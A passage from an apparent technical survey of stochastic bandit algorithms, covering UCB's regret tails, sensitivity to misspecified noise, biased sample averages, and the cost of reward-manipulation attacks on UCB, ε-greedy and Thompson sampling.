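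The upper bound follows from Markov's inequality. The expected regret is of order log T, so the probability of regret of at least cT is at most of order (log T)/T. The lower bound compares two worlds, as in the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. In the alternative world, the arm that is best in the real world is the worse one, and the learner abandons it after a number of pulls proportional to log T. In the real world, the same arm can produce similar rewards by bad luck. The probability of this is exponentially small in the number of pulls, which is only proportional to log T, so it is a power of 1/T.

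Overestimating an inferior arm cannot plausibly cause so much regret. To keep the learner on that arm for a constant fraction of the run, the arm would have to produce unusually high rewards a number of times proportional to T. Fan and Glynn also proved that in runs with large regret, the inferior arm's average is almost always close to its true mean, so the error is in the best arm's average.

In the running example, with means 0.6 and 0.5, early zeros can stop KL-UCB from pulling the better arm for a long time. If that arm returns 0 on each of its first m pulls, its index is 1 − t^(−1/m), which stays below 0.5 until round 2^m. Ten zeros in a row have probability about 1 in 9,500 and keep the arm from being pulled until round 1,024. Twenty have probability about 1 in 91 million and delay the next pull until round 1,048,576. Each further zero doubles the wait and multiplies the probability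 by 0.4, so the probability of waiting beyond round x falls like 1/x^1.32.

This matches Fan and Glynn's formula for Bernoulli arms. The regret tail is lighter than 1/x in this case because a run of zeros is less likely from the better arm than from the worse one. The exponent approaches 1 as the means get closer. In their simulations, the worse arm had mean 0.4 and the better one 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525, over horizons of 3,400 to 10,000 rounds. The measured exponents approached the predicted values of 1.26, 1.36 and 1.46.

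*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* extends the upper bounds on the tail to a version of KL-UCB for much broader classes of rewards, including all distributions on a bounded range. The bound is exact when rewards take finitely many values. The 1/x law does not hold for every problem with bounded rewards. For example, if the best arm always gives the maximum reward, its early rewards can never be unusually low.

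Most runs show no sign of this. For two normal arms with σ = 1 and a gap of 0.1, Fan and Glynn's results on typical behaviour imply a regret of about 276 after a million rounds, give or take 105. This typical spread grows only like √(log T), but the standard deviation over all runs grows almost as fast as √T or faster, because it is dominated by rare runs with very large regret.

### Noise larger than the learner assumes

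An algorithm that matches the Lai–Robbins bound has no margin for error about the noise. Suppose it assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². Its bonus corresponds to ρ = 2σ², so the probability of a wait until round t is about 1/t^(σ²/σ₀²). Fan and Glynn prove that the regret tail has exactly this exponent. If the true variance is even slightly larger than the assumed one, the expected regret grows at least nearly as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). This is about √T when the true variance is twice the assumed one, and about T^(3/4) when it is four times as large.

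The learner can also know the variance but be wrong about how rewards depend on each other. Fan and Glynn consider rewards that depend on the previous reward from the same arm, with a correlation of β between successive rewards. Low rewards then tend to follow low rewards, so a misleading start is more likely. The probability that regret reaches a constant fraction of T falls no faster than 1/T^((1−β)/(1+β)). With β = 0.3, the exponent is 0.54, and the expected regret grows at least like T^0.46. Simulations with normal arms whose means differ by 0.1 agree closely with this bound.

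UCB1 is less fragile because its ρ is four times the threshold for rewards between 0 and 1. It can therefore tolerate up to four times the assumed variance, but its regret is about four times as large.

### Paying for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn prove that multiplying ρ by 1 + b, starting from the threshold, changes the tail from about 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b) for normal rewards and multiplies the long-run expected regret by 1 + b. They also prove that any algorithm whose probability of losing a constant fraction of T falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1+b) on every problem must have expected regret at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins bound. In their simulations of normal arms with means 0.1 and 0 over 7,000 rounds, the tail exponents were close to the predicted 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

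Knowing the horizon also helps. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*, describe an earlier analysis of UCB1 in which the probability that regret exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of log T is at most of order 1/(log T)³. This bound decreases very slowly, since squaring the number of rounds only divides it by eight. The decrease is slow because the learner can lose several times log T by neglecting the best arm for a number of rounds only proportional to log T, so the t in 1/t⁴ is of order log T instead of T.

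Using log T in the width instead of log t makes the early bonus so large that a bad start is very unlikely to shut out the best arm. Regret then stays of order log T with probability at least about 1 − 1/T. Salomon and Audibert prove that no anytime algorithm can do this for all rewards between 0 and 1, unless it knows the best arm's mean. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi find it surprising that knowing the horizon matters so much here. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) also finds a gap between the best possible tails with and without a known horizon.

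A much lighter tail requires giving up logarithmic regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, prove that if an algorithm is consistent, the worst-case probability of losing a constant fraction of T cannot fall exponentially in any power of T. They propose a different width,

σ·√(η T log T) / N_i,

where η is a tuning parameter. This width is √(T/N_i) times the usual one, so it is enormous for an arm with few pulls, but it shrinks like 1/N_i instead of 1/√N_i. The learner tries every arm many times before it trusts any average, then stops exploring quickly. For two arms, the worst-case regret is still of order √(T log T), and the probability of losing a constant fraction of T falls like exp(−c√T) for some c > 0. No algorithm with near-optimal worst-case regret can have a faster rate. The regret also keeps growing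 at roughly √T if the learner has underestimated σ.

The loss on easy problems can be large. In the running example, with σ = 1/2 and η = 4, equating the two indices gives about 36,000 pulls of the worse arm after a million rounds. The regret is then about 3,600, compared with 249 for UCB1. A width ten times smaller reduces the regret to about 370, but there is still no logarithmic guarantee.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested their design on two normal arms with means 0.2 and 0.8 and σ = 1, using 5,000 runs of 500 rounds. Always pulling the better arm earns 400 on average. Standard UCB averaged between 350 and 390, depending on the size of its bonus, and the new design averaged 393 at its best setting. The main difference was that standard UCB had a cluster of runs that earned about 100, the average for always pulling the worse arm, while the new design had almost none.

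The comparison is somewhat unfair to UCB, though. The four bonuses they tried correspond to values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.64, while the threshold for σ = 1 is 2. The results show how badly UCB can fail when the bonus is too small, and that the new design tolerates a poor setting much better, but they are little evidence of how UCB performs with a bonus above the threshold.

### Averages that run low

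UCB's slowness to correct underestimates also biases the data it collects. Suppose an experimenter pulls a Bernoulli arm with mean 0.5 once, stops if the reward is 0, and pulls it once more if the reward is 1. The average is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is only 0.375. The bias arises because the experimenter leaves an average of 0 uncorrected but pulls again after a reward of 1, when a second reward can lower the average but not raise it.

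There is a general formula behind this. If a rule decides whether to pull an arm using only past rewards, the total of the arm's rewards minus N times its mean is zero in expectation, where N is the random number of pulls. Writing X̄ for the average of those rewards, this means that E[N(X̄ − μ)] = 0, which rearranges to

E[X̄] − μ = −Cov(N, X̄) / E[N].

A bandit algorithm pulls an arm more often when its average is high, so the covariance is positive and the average is too low in expectation. Wang and colleagues credit Nie and colleagues (2018) with the direction of the bias, and they calculate its size for UCB. The result depends on the arm:

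- For an inferior arm, the bias is small compared with the random error, because the arm has few pulls.
- A single best arm has almost no bias. It receives nearly all of the pulls whatever its luck, so N hardly depends on X̄.
- If several arms tie for best, small differences in luck decide how the learner divides its pulls between them. Each arm gets a constant share of the rounds, yet under UCB1 its bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks only like 1/√(log T).

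The bias in tied arms can distort a statistical test. Wang and colleagues consider UCB1 with three tied arms, normal rewards and σ = 0.99. A one-sided test of whether an arm's mean is below its true value should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but their formula gives a rate of 6.8% after 1,000 rounds and about 6.6% after 10,000. In a clinical trial, such a test could lead researchers to drop a treatment that is as good as the others. Two-sided tests are much safer, because the extra false alarms on the low side cancel the missing ones on the high side, leaving a smaller error. If the experimenter knows σ and the number of tied arms, adding a known amount to the test statistic corrects the one-sided test.

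Exploring more reduces the bias but increases regret. Wang and colleagues prove that, for widths of the form f_t/√N_i above the threshold, the bias of every arm except a single best one, measured in standard errors and multiplied by the square root of the regret, tends to a constant that does not depend on f_t. Halving the bias therefore requires four times the regret. In the running example, halving the worse arm's bias of about a tenth of a standard error would raise UCB1's long-run regret from 276 to about 1,100.

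### Why early rewards must be honest

UCB's logarithmic guarantee depends on serious underestimates of the best arm being rare, not on the learner detecting them quickly. In the example with 50 pulls and a shortfall of 0.8, the learner would take about 1.5 million rounds to detect the error, and the guarantee holds only because honest rewards produce such a shortfall with probability below 10⁻²⁷.

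That probability applies to rewards as the arm generates them. Someone who deliberately lowers the rewards can make the underestimate certain, and the learner will then treat the arm as if it really were poor. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart from the data it has. More unaltered rewards from that arm would reveal the difference, but the low estimate keeps the learner from collecting them. The logarithmic guarantee therefore assumes that no one has altered the early rewards, which determine an arm's average while it has few pulls.

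## How can altered rewards steer UCB to a bad arm?

Unaltered rewards almost never make UCB neglect the best arm for long. An attacker who can alter the rewards can make it neglect every arm except the one they want it to pull. Jun and colleagues proved in 2018 that the attacker can do this with changes whose total grows only like log T, while the learner's loss grows in proportion to T.

### An attacker between the arms and the learner

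In each round of their model, the learner pulls an arm and the arm generates a reward. An attacker sees both and subtracts an amount c_t, which may be zero or negative, from the reward. The learner receives only the altered reward and doesn't know that the attacker exists.

The attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm, numbered K, that is not the best one. From here on, the gap Δ_i is the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target in T − o(T) rounds, so the share of rounds spent on other arms tends to zero as T grows. The attack cost is |c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_T|, the sum of the absolute changes.

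Jun and colleagues had in mind large systems that recommend news or place advertisements. One component of such a system may choose what to show, another collect the clicks and a third update the algorithm, so an intruder could alter rewards as they pass between components. An attacker could then keep showing certain articles to readers with particular political views, or steer most patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment.

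This attacker acts after seeing which arm the learner pulled. Much of the work on robust bandits assumes a weaker adversary, who must decide how to change every arm's reward before the learner chooses an arm.

### Lowering every other arm

Suppose first that the attacker knows all the means. The *oracle attack* does not change the target's rewards. Whenever the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker subtracts max{μ_i − μ_K + ε, 0} from the reward, for some fixed ε > 0. Every arm other than the target then has an altered mean of at most μ_K − ε, so the target is the best arm under the altered rewards.

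Subtracting a constant from an arm's rewards changes their mean but not their noise. The altered rewards are still independent draws from a fixed sub-Gaussian distribution, so UCB's theorem applies to them. It guarantees that the learner rarely pulls any arm except the target. The attacker alters rewards only on those rare pulls, so the theorem also limits the total change the attacker makes.

For the learner that Jun and colleagues attack, whose width is 3σ√(log t / N_i), the theorem of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi allows at most 36σ²(log T)/ε² + 1.8 expected pulls of an arm whose mean is ε or more below the best one. The expected cost of the oracle attack is therefore at most

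Σ_{i≠K} (Δ_i + ε) · ( 36σ²(log T)/ε² + 1.8 ),

which is logarithmic in T.

For example, suppose a learner plays ten million rounds with two normal arms that have means 0.1 and 0 and noise σ = 0.1. Without an attack, it pulls the worse arm about 145 times, an estimate found by setting the two indices equal, and its regret is about 15. Now suppose the attacker targets the worse arm with ε = 0.1, and so subtracts 0.2 from every reward of the better arm. The better arm's altered rewards have mean −0.1, so the gap is still 0.1 but the target has the higher mean. The learner therefore pulls the better arm about 145 times and the target in all other rounds. The changes to the rewards total about 29, and the learner's regret is about a million.

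The attacker can lower this cost by subtracting more from each reward. The number of rewards the attacker has to alter falls like 1/ε², while the amount subtracted from each rises only in proportion to Δ_i + ε. In the example, the bound on the expected cost is 116 for ε = 0.1 and about 8 for ε = 1. It is lowest, at about 7, when ε is near 1.9. Beyond that, the learner pulls the arm only once or twice anyway, so a larger ε just increases the amount subtracted. Jun and colleagues show that the best ε grows like √(log T), and that the cost of the oracle attack with this ε is of order K√(log T). The attacker has to know the horizon T to choose this ε.

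A cruder attack subtracts the same constant A from every reward of every arm except the target. It succeeds if A is larger than the largest gap and fails if A is smaller. Jun and colleagues simulated this over 10,000 rounds with arm means of 1 and 0. With A = 1.2, the learner pulled the target almost every time. With A = 0.8, the better arm still had an apparent mean of 0.2, above the target's 0, so an attacker in this position subtracts 0.8 in almost every round without steering the learner to the target. An attacker who doesn't know the gaps has to guess A, and a guess that is too high changes the rewards more than necessary.

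### Why raising the target is expensive

An attacker who knows the means could instead add Δ + ε to each of the target's rewards, where Δ is the largest gap. The target would then be the best arm in the altered problem, as it is when the attacker makes every other arm look bad.

An attacker who raises the target's reward must alter it every time the learner pulls the target, and a successful attack makes the learner pull it almost all the time. In the example, adding 0.2 to the target's reward in nearly ten million rounds changes the rewards by a total of about two million, compared with 29 for lowering the other arm's reward by the same 0.2.

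Raising the target arm's rewards only at the beginning doesn't help. If the attacker adds a total of S to them, the arm's average after n pulls is higher by S/n, and this increase shrinks because the learner pulls the target in almost every round while the attack is working. Lowering an arm's average has a longer effect because the learner stops pulling that arm. The attacker doesn't have to alter its rewards again until its bonus has grown enough for another pull.

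The comparison depends on what the attacker can do. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add fake records, with rewards in the valid range, before the learner starts. If the target arm's mean is close to the bottom of that range, the most efficient attack on UCB has to assign a substantial share of its fake records to the target arm.

### An attack that does not need the means

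In practice the attacker won't know the arms' mean rewards. But they see every reward before and after the changes, so they can estimate the means from averages, as the learner does.

The attack of Jun and colleagues leaves the first K rounds alone, in which the learner pulls each arm once. After that, whenever the learner pulls an arm i other than the target, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the arm's average down to

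X̄_K − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀

or lower. If the average is already that low, the attacker does nothing. Here X̄_K and N_K are the target's average and pull count, Δ₀ > 0 is a margin that the attacker chooses, and

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/(3δ)) ).

The function β comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Jun and colleagues allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²KN²) for each arm and each number of pulls N. Because the sum of 1/N² over all N is π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ across the K arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average unaltered reward stays within β(N) of that arm's true mean throughout the run.

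The attacker never alters the target's rewards, so the target's average obeys this bound. At the time of an attack, the average may be up to β(N_K) above its true mean. Later it can be at most β(N_K) below it, because β shrinks as pulls accumulate. The average can therefore fall by at most 2β(N_K) after the attack. Subtracting both this amount and Δ₀ keeps arm i's average at least Δ₀ below the target's until the learner pulls arm i again.

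To state the theorem, let

n = 2 + 9σ²(log T)/Δ₀².

If T ≥ 2K and δ ≤ 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner pulls the target in at least T − (K − 1)n rounds, and the attack cost is at most

n Σ_{i≠K} (Δ_i + Δ₀) + σ(K − 1)√( 32n · log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) ).

The pull count follows from the UCB rule. When the learner returns to arm i in round t, the arm's index must be at least as high as the target's. Its average is at least Δ₀ lower, so its bonus has to make up the difference:

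3σ√(log t / N_i) ≥ Δ₀ + 3σ√(log t / N_K).

The learner pulls arm i again at round t only if N_i is below 9σ²(log t)/Δ₀². The inequality also implies that arm i always has fewer pulls than the target arm, and the second half of the proof uses this fact.

The total amount the attacker has subtracted from arm i's rewards, divided by the arm's N_i pulls, equals the average of the original rewards minus the average the attacker required at the last attack. The original average is at most μ_i + β(N_i), and the required average is at least μ_K − 3β(N_K) − Δ₀. Since N_i is smaller than N_K, the difference is at most Δ_i + Δ₀ + 4β(N_i). Multiplying this by N_i, which is at most n, and summing over the arms gives the theorem's bound on the total amount subtracted.

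In the example, with δ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.1, n is about 147. With probability at least 95%, the learner pulls the better arm at most 147 times in ten million rounds, and the attack cost is at most about 56. Roughly half of this bound comes from lowering the arm's rewards by Δ + Δ₀, and the rest comes from noise. The oracle attack with the same margin has an attack cost of about 29, so not knowing the means adds only about 27 to the bound.

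A larger Δ₀ reduces the number of pulls, as a larger ε does in the oracle attack. If the attacker knows T, Jun and colleagues recommend a Δ₀ of order σ√(log T). The total change to the rewards is then of order Kσ√(log T), up to log log T factors, and the part that depends on the gaps stops growing with T. For Δ₀ = σ√(log T), which is about 0.4 in the example, the theorem's bound on the number of pulls falls from 56 to about 11. They describe this as better than the oracle attack, which is true only if the oracle attack's ε is fixed. By the calculation in their appendix, an oracle attacker who also knows T and tunes ε to it needs a total change of the same order. They left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T can keep the total change to order √(log T).

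### One altered reward in ten million

Jun and colleagues simulated their attack on two normal arms, with the worse arm as the target and δ = 0.05, in 100 runs of ten million rounds each. With the attack, the learner pulled the target in all but 2 of the ten million rounds. Without it, the learner pulled the same arm 156 times, close to the 145 pulls expected when the gap between the arms' mean rewards equals the standard deviation of the noise.

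The learner pulled the better arm twice. The first pull came in the opening rounds, when the learner tries each arm once and the attacker does nothing, so the attacker altered only the reward from the second pull.

The waiting time of an underestimated arm explains why this was enough. An arm with N pulls whose average is D below the leader's returns at about round exp(N·D²/(9σ²)). To keep it out for all T rounds, the attacker needs

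D = 3σ√(log T / N).

With σ = 0.1, T = 10⁷, a gap of 0.1 and N = 2, log T is about 16.1 and D is 0.3 × √8.06, or about 0.85. The better arm's average must therefore be about 0.85 below the target's. Ignoring noise, its unaltered average is 0.1 above the target's, so the attacker has to lower it by about 0.95. That average covers two rewards, so the total reduction is about 1.9, all of which must come from the second reward. The learner then loses 0.1 in almost every round, or about a million over the run.

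Most of that reduction comes from the term 2β(N_K) rather than the margin Δ₀. If the learner returns to the better arm in round 3, the target has had only one pull, and β(1) is 0.31 with these settings, so the rule requires a shortfall of 0.62 plus Δ₀. Any Δ₀ above about 0.23 then keeps the learner from pulling the better arm again for more than ten million rounds. With Δ₀ = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.72, and the learner pulls that arm again after roughly 100,000 rounds.

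By the time the learner returns to the arm, the target has so many pulls that β(N_K) is close to zero, and the rule requires a shortfall of only about 0.1. The learner pulls the arm several times in a row, its unaltered rewards raise its average, and the attacker has to start changing rewards again. By round one million the arm has had about 120 pulls, and the attacker has changed its rewards by about 0.2 per pull. Jun and colleagues saw the start of this pattern in their plots, where a large early attack was followed by slow growth in the total change to the rewards. They also found that a larger Δ₀ reduced this total.

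### The fewest pulls are the cheapest

Ignoring noise, an attacker who keeps an arm out for the whole run after N pulls has to change its rewards by a total of

N·(Δ + D) = N·Δ + 3σ√(N log T).

Both terms grow with N, so the attacker should stop the pulls as early as possible. The example gives these figures:

| Pulls of the better arm | Shortfall needed | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.3 |
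| 2 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 138 |

The required reduction depends only weakly on the horizon. Squaring the number of rounds, from 10⁷ to 10¹⁴, doubles log T and raises the total reduction for two pulls from 1.9 to 2.6. A neglected arm's bonus grows only like √(log t), so one slightly larger early reduction can keep the arm from being pulled over a much longer horizon.

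Zuo (2024), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, turned this into an attack that works for every T at once, which settled the question that Jun and colleagues had left open. An attacker who knows T needs only one move. As *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), an early version of the same work, points out, it is enough to push each arm's first reward about 3σ√(log T) below the target's, plus a few σ for noise. An attacker who doesn't know T cannot calculate this amount. Zuo's solution is to demand a shortfall that grows exponentially with the number of pulls. Each time the learner pulls an arm i other than the target, the attacker lowers its average to at most

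X̄_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σ·exp(N_i),

where N_i includes the current pull. Unlike Jun and colleagues' attacker, this one alters rewards from an arm's very first pull.

The learner returns to arm i in round t only if the arm's bonus exceeds 3σ·exp(N_i). The bonus is never more than 3σ√(log t), so the learner can't return once exp(N_i) ≥ √(log t), or equivalently N_i ≥ ½ log log t. The learner therefore pulls each arm at most ½ log log T times, rounded up. This limit is 2 for ten million rounds and stays at 2 until T exceeds about 5 × 10²³.

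The exponential growth keeps the attacker's uncertainty about T from costing much. The first demand is 3σ times 2.7 and the second is 3σ times 7.4, so the last demand can overshoot what was needed by a factor of at most e. Adding up all the pulls of an arm contributes at most another factor of order log log T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total cost is of order

Kσ√(log T) + Σ_{i≠K} Δ_i,

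up to log log T factors, for every T. In the example, the attacker's first reduction puts the better arm about 1.44 below the target, which would keep it out for about ten billion rounds. The cost is about 1.5.

Zuo compared the two attacks on UCB over a million rounds, with two normal arms and the worse one as the target. These are some of the attack costs:

| σ | Gap | Attack of Jun and colleagues | Attack of Zuo |
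|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 |

The learner never pulled the better arm more than twice in any run under Zuo's attack. An attacker has to subtract the gap from every reward of the better arm, so each extra unit of gap raises the attack cost by roughly the number of times that arm is pulled. With σ = 0.1, the increase is about 118 for Jun and colleagues' attack and about 1.2 for Zuo's. The 118 is close to the 126 pulls that Jun and colleagues' theorem allows for Δ₀ = σ, so these results probably reflect a small margin more than a flaw in their method. Their attack would have been a stronger baseline with a larger Δ₀.

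### Why no attack can be much cheaper

An attacker can't escape the √(log T) altogether. Zuo proved this for two normal arms with the same σ, where the target is worse by Δ. If T is large enough and the attacker spends less than

Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1,

then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm more than T/26 times, so the attack fails. The bound holds even if the attacker knows T.

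The proof uses the last round t in which the learner pulls the target. Suppose the attack has worked, so that the learner has pulled the better arm only a small fraction of the time. Then t is close to T, and the target has so many pulls that its bonus is negligible. The better arm has N₁ pulls and a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N₁). Since the learner still chose the target, the better arm's altered average must have been lower than the target's by at least almost that whole bonus.

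Without the attacker's changes, the better arm's average would be about Δ above the target's. With probability 0.9, noise lowers it by at most β(N₁), which is less than the bonus for any number of pulls. The attacker must cause the rest of the drop needed for UCB to choose the target. Changes totaling C can move the better arm's average by at most C/N₁, and the target's average by much less. C must therefore be at least N₁·Δ plus some constant times σ√(N₁ log t). This is smallest when N₁ = 1, which gives Δ plus a constant times σ√(log t).

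In this step, the printed proof subtracts 0.2σ for the target's bonus, but its own inequality gives 0.6σ. With the correct value, the constant is no longer positive in the worst case. Replacing T/26 with T/100 fixes the proof, so the order √(log T) still holds.

The constants leave a wide gap between the bound and the attack. In the example, the bound subtracts 1, which makes it negative, so it rules out nothing. Without that 1, the argument behind it implies that the attacker must change the rewards by a total of at least 0.19, whereas the noise-free calculation for a single pull gives 1.3. The gap arises because the proof allows the better arm's honest rewards to be as unlucky as they plausibly could be, for any number of pulls. Such bad luck would greatly reduce the change the attacker has to make, but an attacker can't count on it.

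### Small in total, large in one place

The attack cost is the same for one change of 1.9 as for 190 changes of 0.01, but the single change is easier to detect. With σ = 0.1, it equals 19 standard deviations, so any outlier check would flag that reward.

The attacker can make each change less conspicuous by making it smaller, but must then make more changes. With an ε of 0.12, an oracle attacker subtracts 0.22, about two standard deviations, from each reward of the better arm. The learner then pulls that arm about 100 times, and the total subtracted rises from 1.9 to 22, which is still tiny compared with the million that the learner loses.

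Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object to the whole attack model because nobody can rewrite the ratings that thousands of real customers submit to a restaurant app, and because real feedback such as clicks or star ratings has a fixed range. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the attacker needs access to the rewards in every round but has to alter only one or two. The second is more serious because, if rewards can only be 0 or 1, the attacker can't subtract 1.9 from any of them, and a single altered reward is no longer enough.

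## Is the weakness optimism, or low regret itself?

There are two competing explanations for why UCB is so easy to steer. The first is that the UCB rule is deterministic, so anyone who knows the averages and pull counts can calculate when the learner will return to a neglected arm. The early version of Zuo's paper takes this view, calling UCB "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomized ones such as ε-greedy. The second is that UCB has low regret. A learner keeps its regret low by rarely pulling arms that look bad, and an attacker who can alter rewards can make any arm look bad.

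If the weakness comes from UCB's optimism, algorithms without optimism should be much harder to attack, but if it comes from low regret itself, every low-regret algorithm should be vulnerable.

### Attacking ε-greedy

Jun and colleagues attack ε-greedy the same way they attack UCB, but without the margin Δ₀, because ε-greedy has no bonus to overcome. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker only has to lower that arm's average to X̄_K − 2β(N_K). The target then keeps the highest average, so the learner pulls it whenever it is not exploring.

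The attacker cannot stop the random pulls. If ε_t = cK/t, each arm gets a random pull in round t with probability c/t, or about c log T random pulls over T rounds. Each random pull of arm i yields an honest reward averaging Δ_i above the target's, and the attacker has to cancel that excess. One large early reduction doesn't avoid this, because a reduction of S keeps the arm's average below the target's only until the arm has had about S/Δ_i pulls, and the random pulls continue. The attacker's total reduction is of order (log T)·Σ Δ_i + σK√(log T), up to log log T factors.

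In the simulation, two normal arms had means 0.1 and 0 and σ = 0.1, and the learner explored with probability 1/t. It pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with the attack and in 6 without it. In both cases, the less-used arm got 6 pulls, which is close to the number expected from one opening pull and about four random ones.

The figure of 6 must be for a typical run, because the average is much higher. In about 16% of honest runs, the better arm's first reward is below 0, the worse arm's mean. The learner then usually stays with the worse arm until it pulls the better one at random, and the probability that this takes longer than t rounds is about 1.5/√t. Its expected regret therefore grows at least like √T, so the learner explores too little for a logarithmic guarantee.

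Zuo proves that an attacker cannot avoid changing rewards by a total of order log T against ε-greedy with two normal arms. If each arm gets a random pull with probability c/t and the attacker changes rewards by at most c·Δ(log T)/6 in total, then for large T the learner pulls the better arm more than T/4 times with probability 0.8. If the attack has worked, the last round in which the learner chose the target arm for its higher average comes late in the run. By then the better arm has had at least about (c log T)/2 random pulls, so its unaltered average is close to its mean. The attacker must have lowered that average by nearly Δ, which requires a total reduction of nearly Δ times the number of pulls.

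### Do randomness and the lack of a bonus help?

The low attack cost is not specific to the UCB rule. Thompson sampling is randomized, like ε-greedy, but Zuo shows that its attack cost is only about √(log T), as with UCB, rather than the log T for ε-greedy. In his version, each arm's draw comes from a normal distribution with mean X̄_i and variance 1/N_i. If an arm with N pulls is D behind a well-sampled leader, its chance of winning a given round is at most about exp(−N·D²/2). To make the arm unlikely to win in any of the T rounds, the attacker needs D to be about √(2 log T / N), which has the same form as the shortfall needed against UCB, 3σ√(log T / N). Randomness makes the time of the next pull uncertain, but the attacker can still make that pull improbable.

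Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling resembles his attack on UCB. It requires a shortfall that grows exponentially with the number of pulls, and the learner pulls each non-target arm at most ½ log log T times, rounded up. He also proves a matching lower bound. With two arms and large T, if an attacker changes rewards by a total of no more than Δ + 0.1√(log T), the attack fails with probability of about 0.8, because the learner still pulls the better arm in over a tenth of the rounds.

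In his simulations with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the attack changed Thompson sampling's rewards by a total of 13.0 for σ = 0.1, 19.0 for σ = 1 and 23.8 for σ = 2, compared with 1.3, 14.5 and 30.3 for UCB. The large difference at σ = 0.1 is mostly an artefact. This version of Thompson sampling always assumes a variance of 1, so it explores far too much when the noise is small. The attack also requires a shortfall of at least 4e, or about 10.9, on an arm's first pull, whatever the noise.

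The greedy algorithm is another useful test because it has no exploration bonus. If the attacker lowers the better arm's first reward by Δ plus a few σ, the algorithm never pulls that arm again, so the total change to the rewards does not depend on T. Removing optimism reduces the change the attacker needs to make, since there is no bonus to overcome.

The table below compares several learners over ten million rounds, with two normal arms, a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1. The attack costs again ignore noise and assume the attacker knows T.

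| Learner | Attack cost | Regret without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.1 | Linear in T |
| ε-greedy, ε_t = 1/t | 0.9 | Grows at least like √T |
| Thompson sampling, draws scaled to σ | 0.7 | 3 |
| UCB, width 3σ√(log t / N_i) | 1.3 | 15 |
| ε-greedy, ε_t = min{1, 40/t} | 27 | 27 |

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) proves logarithmic regret for the schedule in the last row, which gives each arm about 270 random pulls. With ε_t = 1/t, attacking ε-greedy takes less manipulation than attacking UCB until T exceeds about 10¹⁶, even though the amount needed grows faster with T for ε-greedy. At realistic horizons, the amount needed depends on how much the learner explores. Among the three learners with logarithmic regret, those with lower regret take less manipulation to attack.

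### A budget the size of the regret

No low-regret algorithm is safe. Suppose arm A has mean 0.6 and arm B has mean 0.5, and the attacker subtracts 0.2 from every reward of A. The learner then receives exactly the rewards it would get in a problem with no attacker where A has mean 0.4 and B has mean 0.5.

Let R be the algorithm's regret on that honest problem. Each pull of A there adds 0.1 to the regret, so the learner pulls A an average of 10R times. It does the same under the attack, because the rewards it receives have the same distributions. The attacker changes A's reward by 0.2 on each pull, for an average total of 0.2 × 10R = 2R. The true regret is 0.1 for each pull of B, which averages 0.1·(T − 10R) in total. For UCB1 over a million rounds, R is about 249, so changes totaling about 500 produce a regret of nearly 100,000.

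The attack also works with a fixed budget. By Markov's inequality, the attacker needs more than 4R with probability at most 1/2, so a budget of 4R causes linear regret in at least half of all runs if R/T goes to zero. The argument also holds for bounded rewards. If both arms are Bernoulli, the attacker can turn each 1 from arm A into a 0 with probability 1/3, which lowers its mean to 0.4 and changes rewards by the same average amount per pull as before.

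This is the oracle attack with an arbitrary learner in place of UCB. Jun and colleagues proved the version for algorithms with logarithmic regret, where the attacker's budget is also logarithmic. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a related theorem for problems in which each arm has d known features that can change from round to round. If an algorithm's worst-case regret without an attacker is at most R, a budget of order R/d can force linear regret. Worst-case regret in this setting is at least of order d√T, so this theorem alone guarantees a successful attack only with a budget of order √T. The argument with arms A and B gives a much smaller budget because it uses the regret on one fixed problem.

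*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) states the result for ordinary bandits and concludes that no algorithm can have regret of order log T + C^β for every attack of total size C, whatever the fixed power β. An attack with C of order log T would make the regret linear, while the bound would be only a power of log T.

The theorem depends on the attacker seeing which arm the learner pulled. Wang and colleagues compare this with corruption, where the adversary must fix the changes to all arms before the pull. To make the best arm look bad, a corrupting adversary has to lower its reward in every round, including the many in which the learner pulls another arm, so the total corruption is of order T. Randomized algorithms can also exploit the fact that this adversary doesn't know the next pull. An attacker who sees the pull first avoids these problems,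 which is another reason why UCB's deterministic rule matters less than it seems to.

### An attacker who does not know the algorithm

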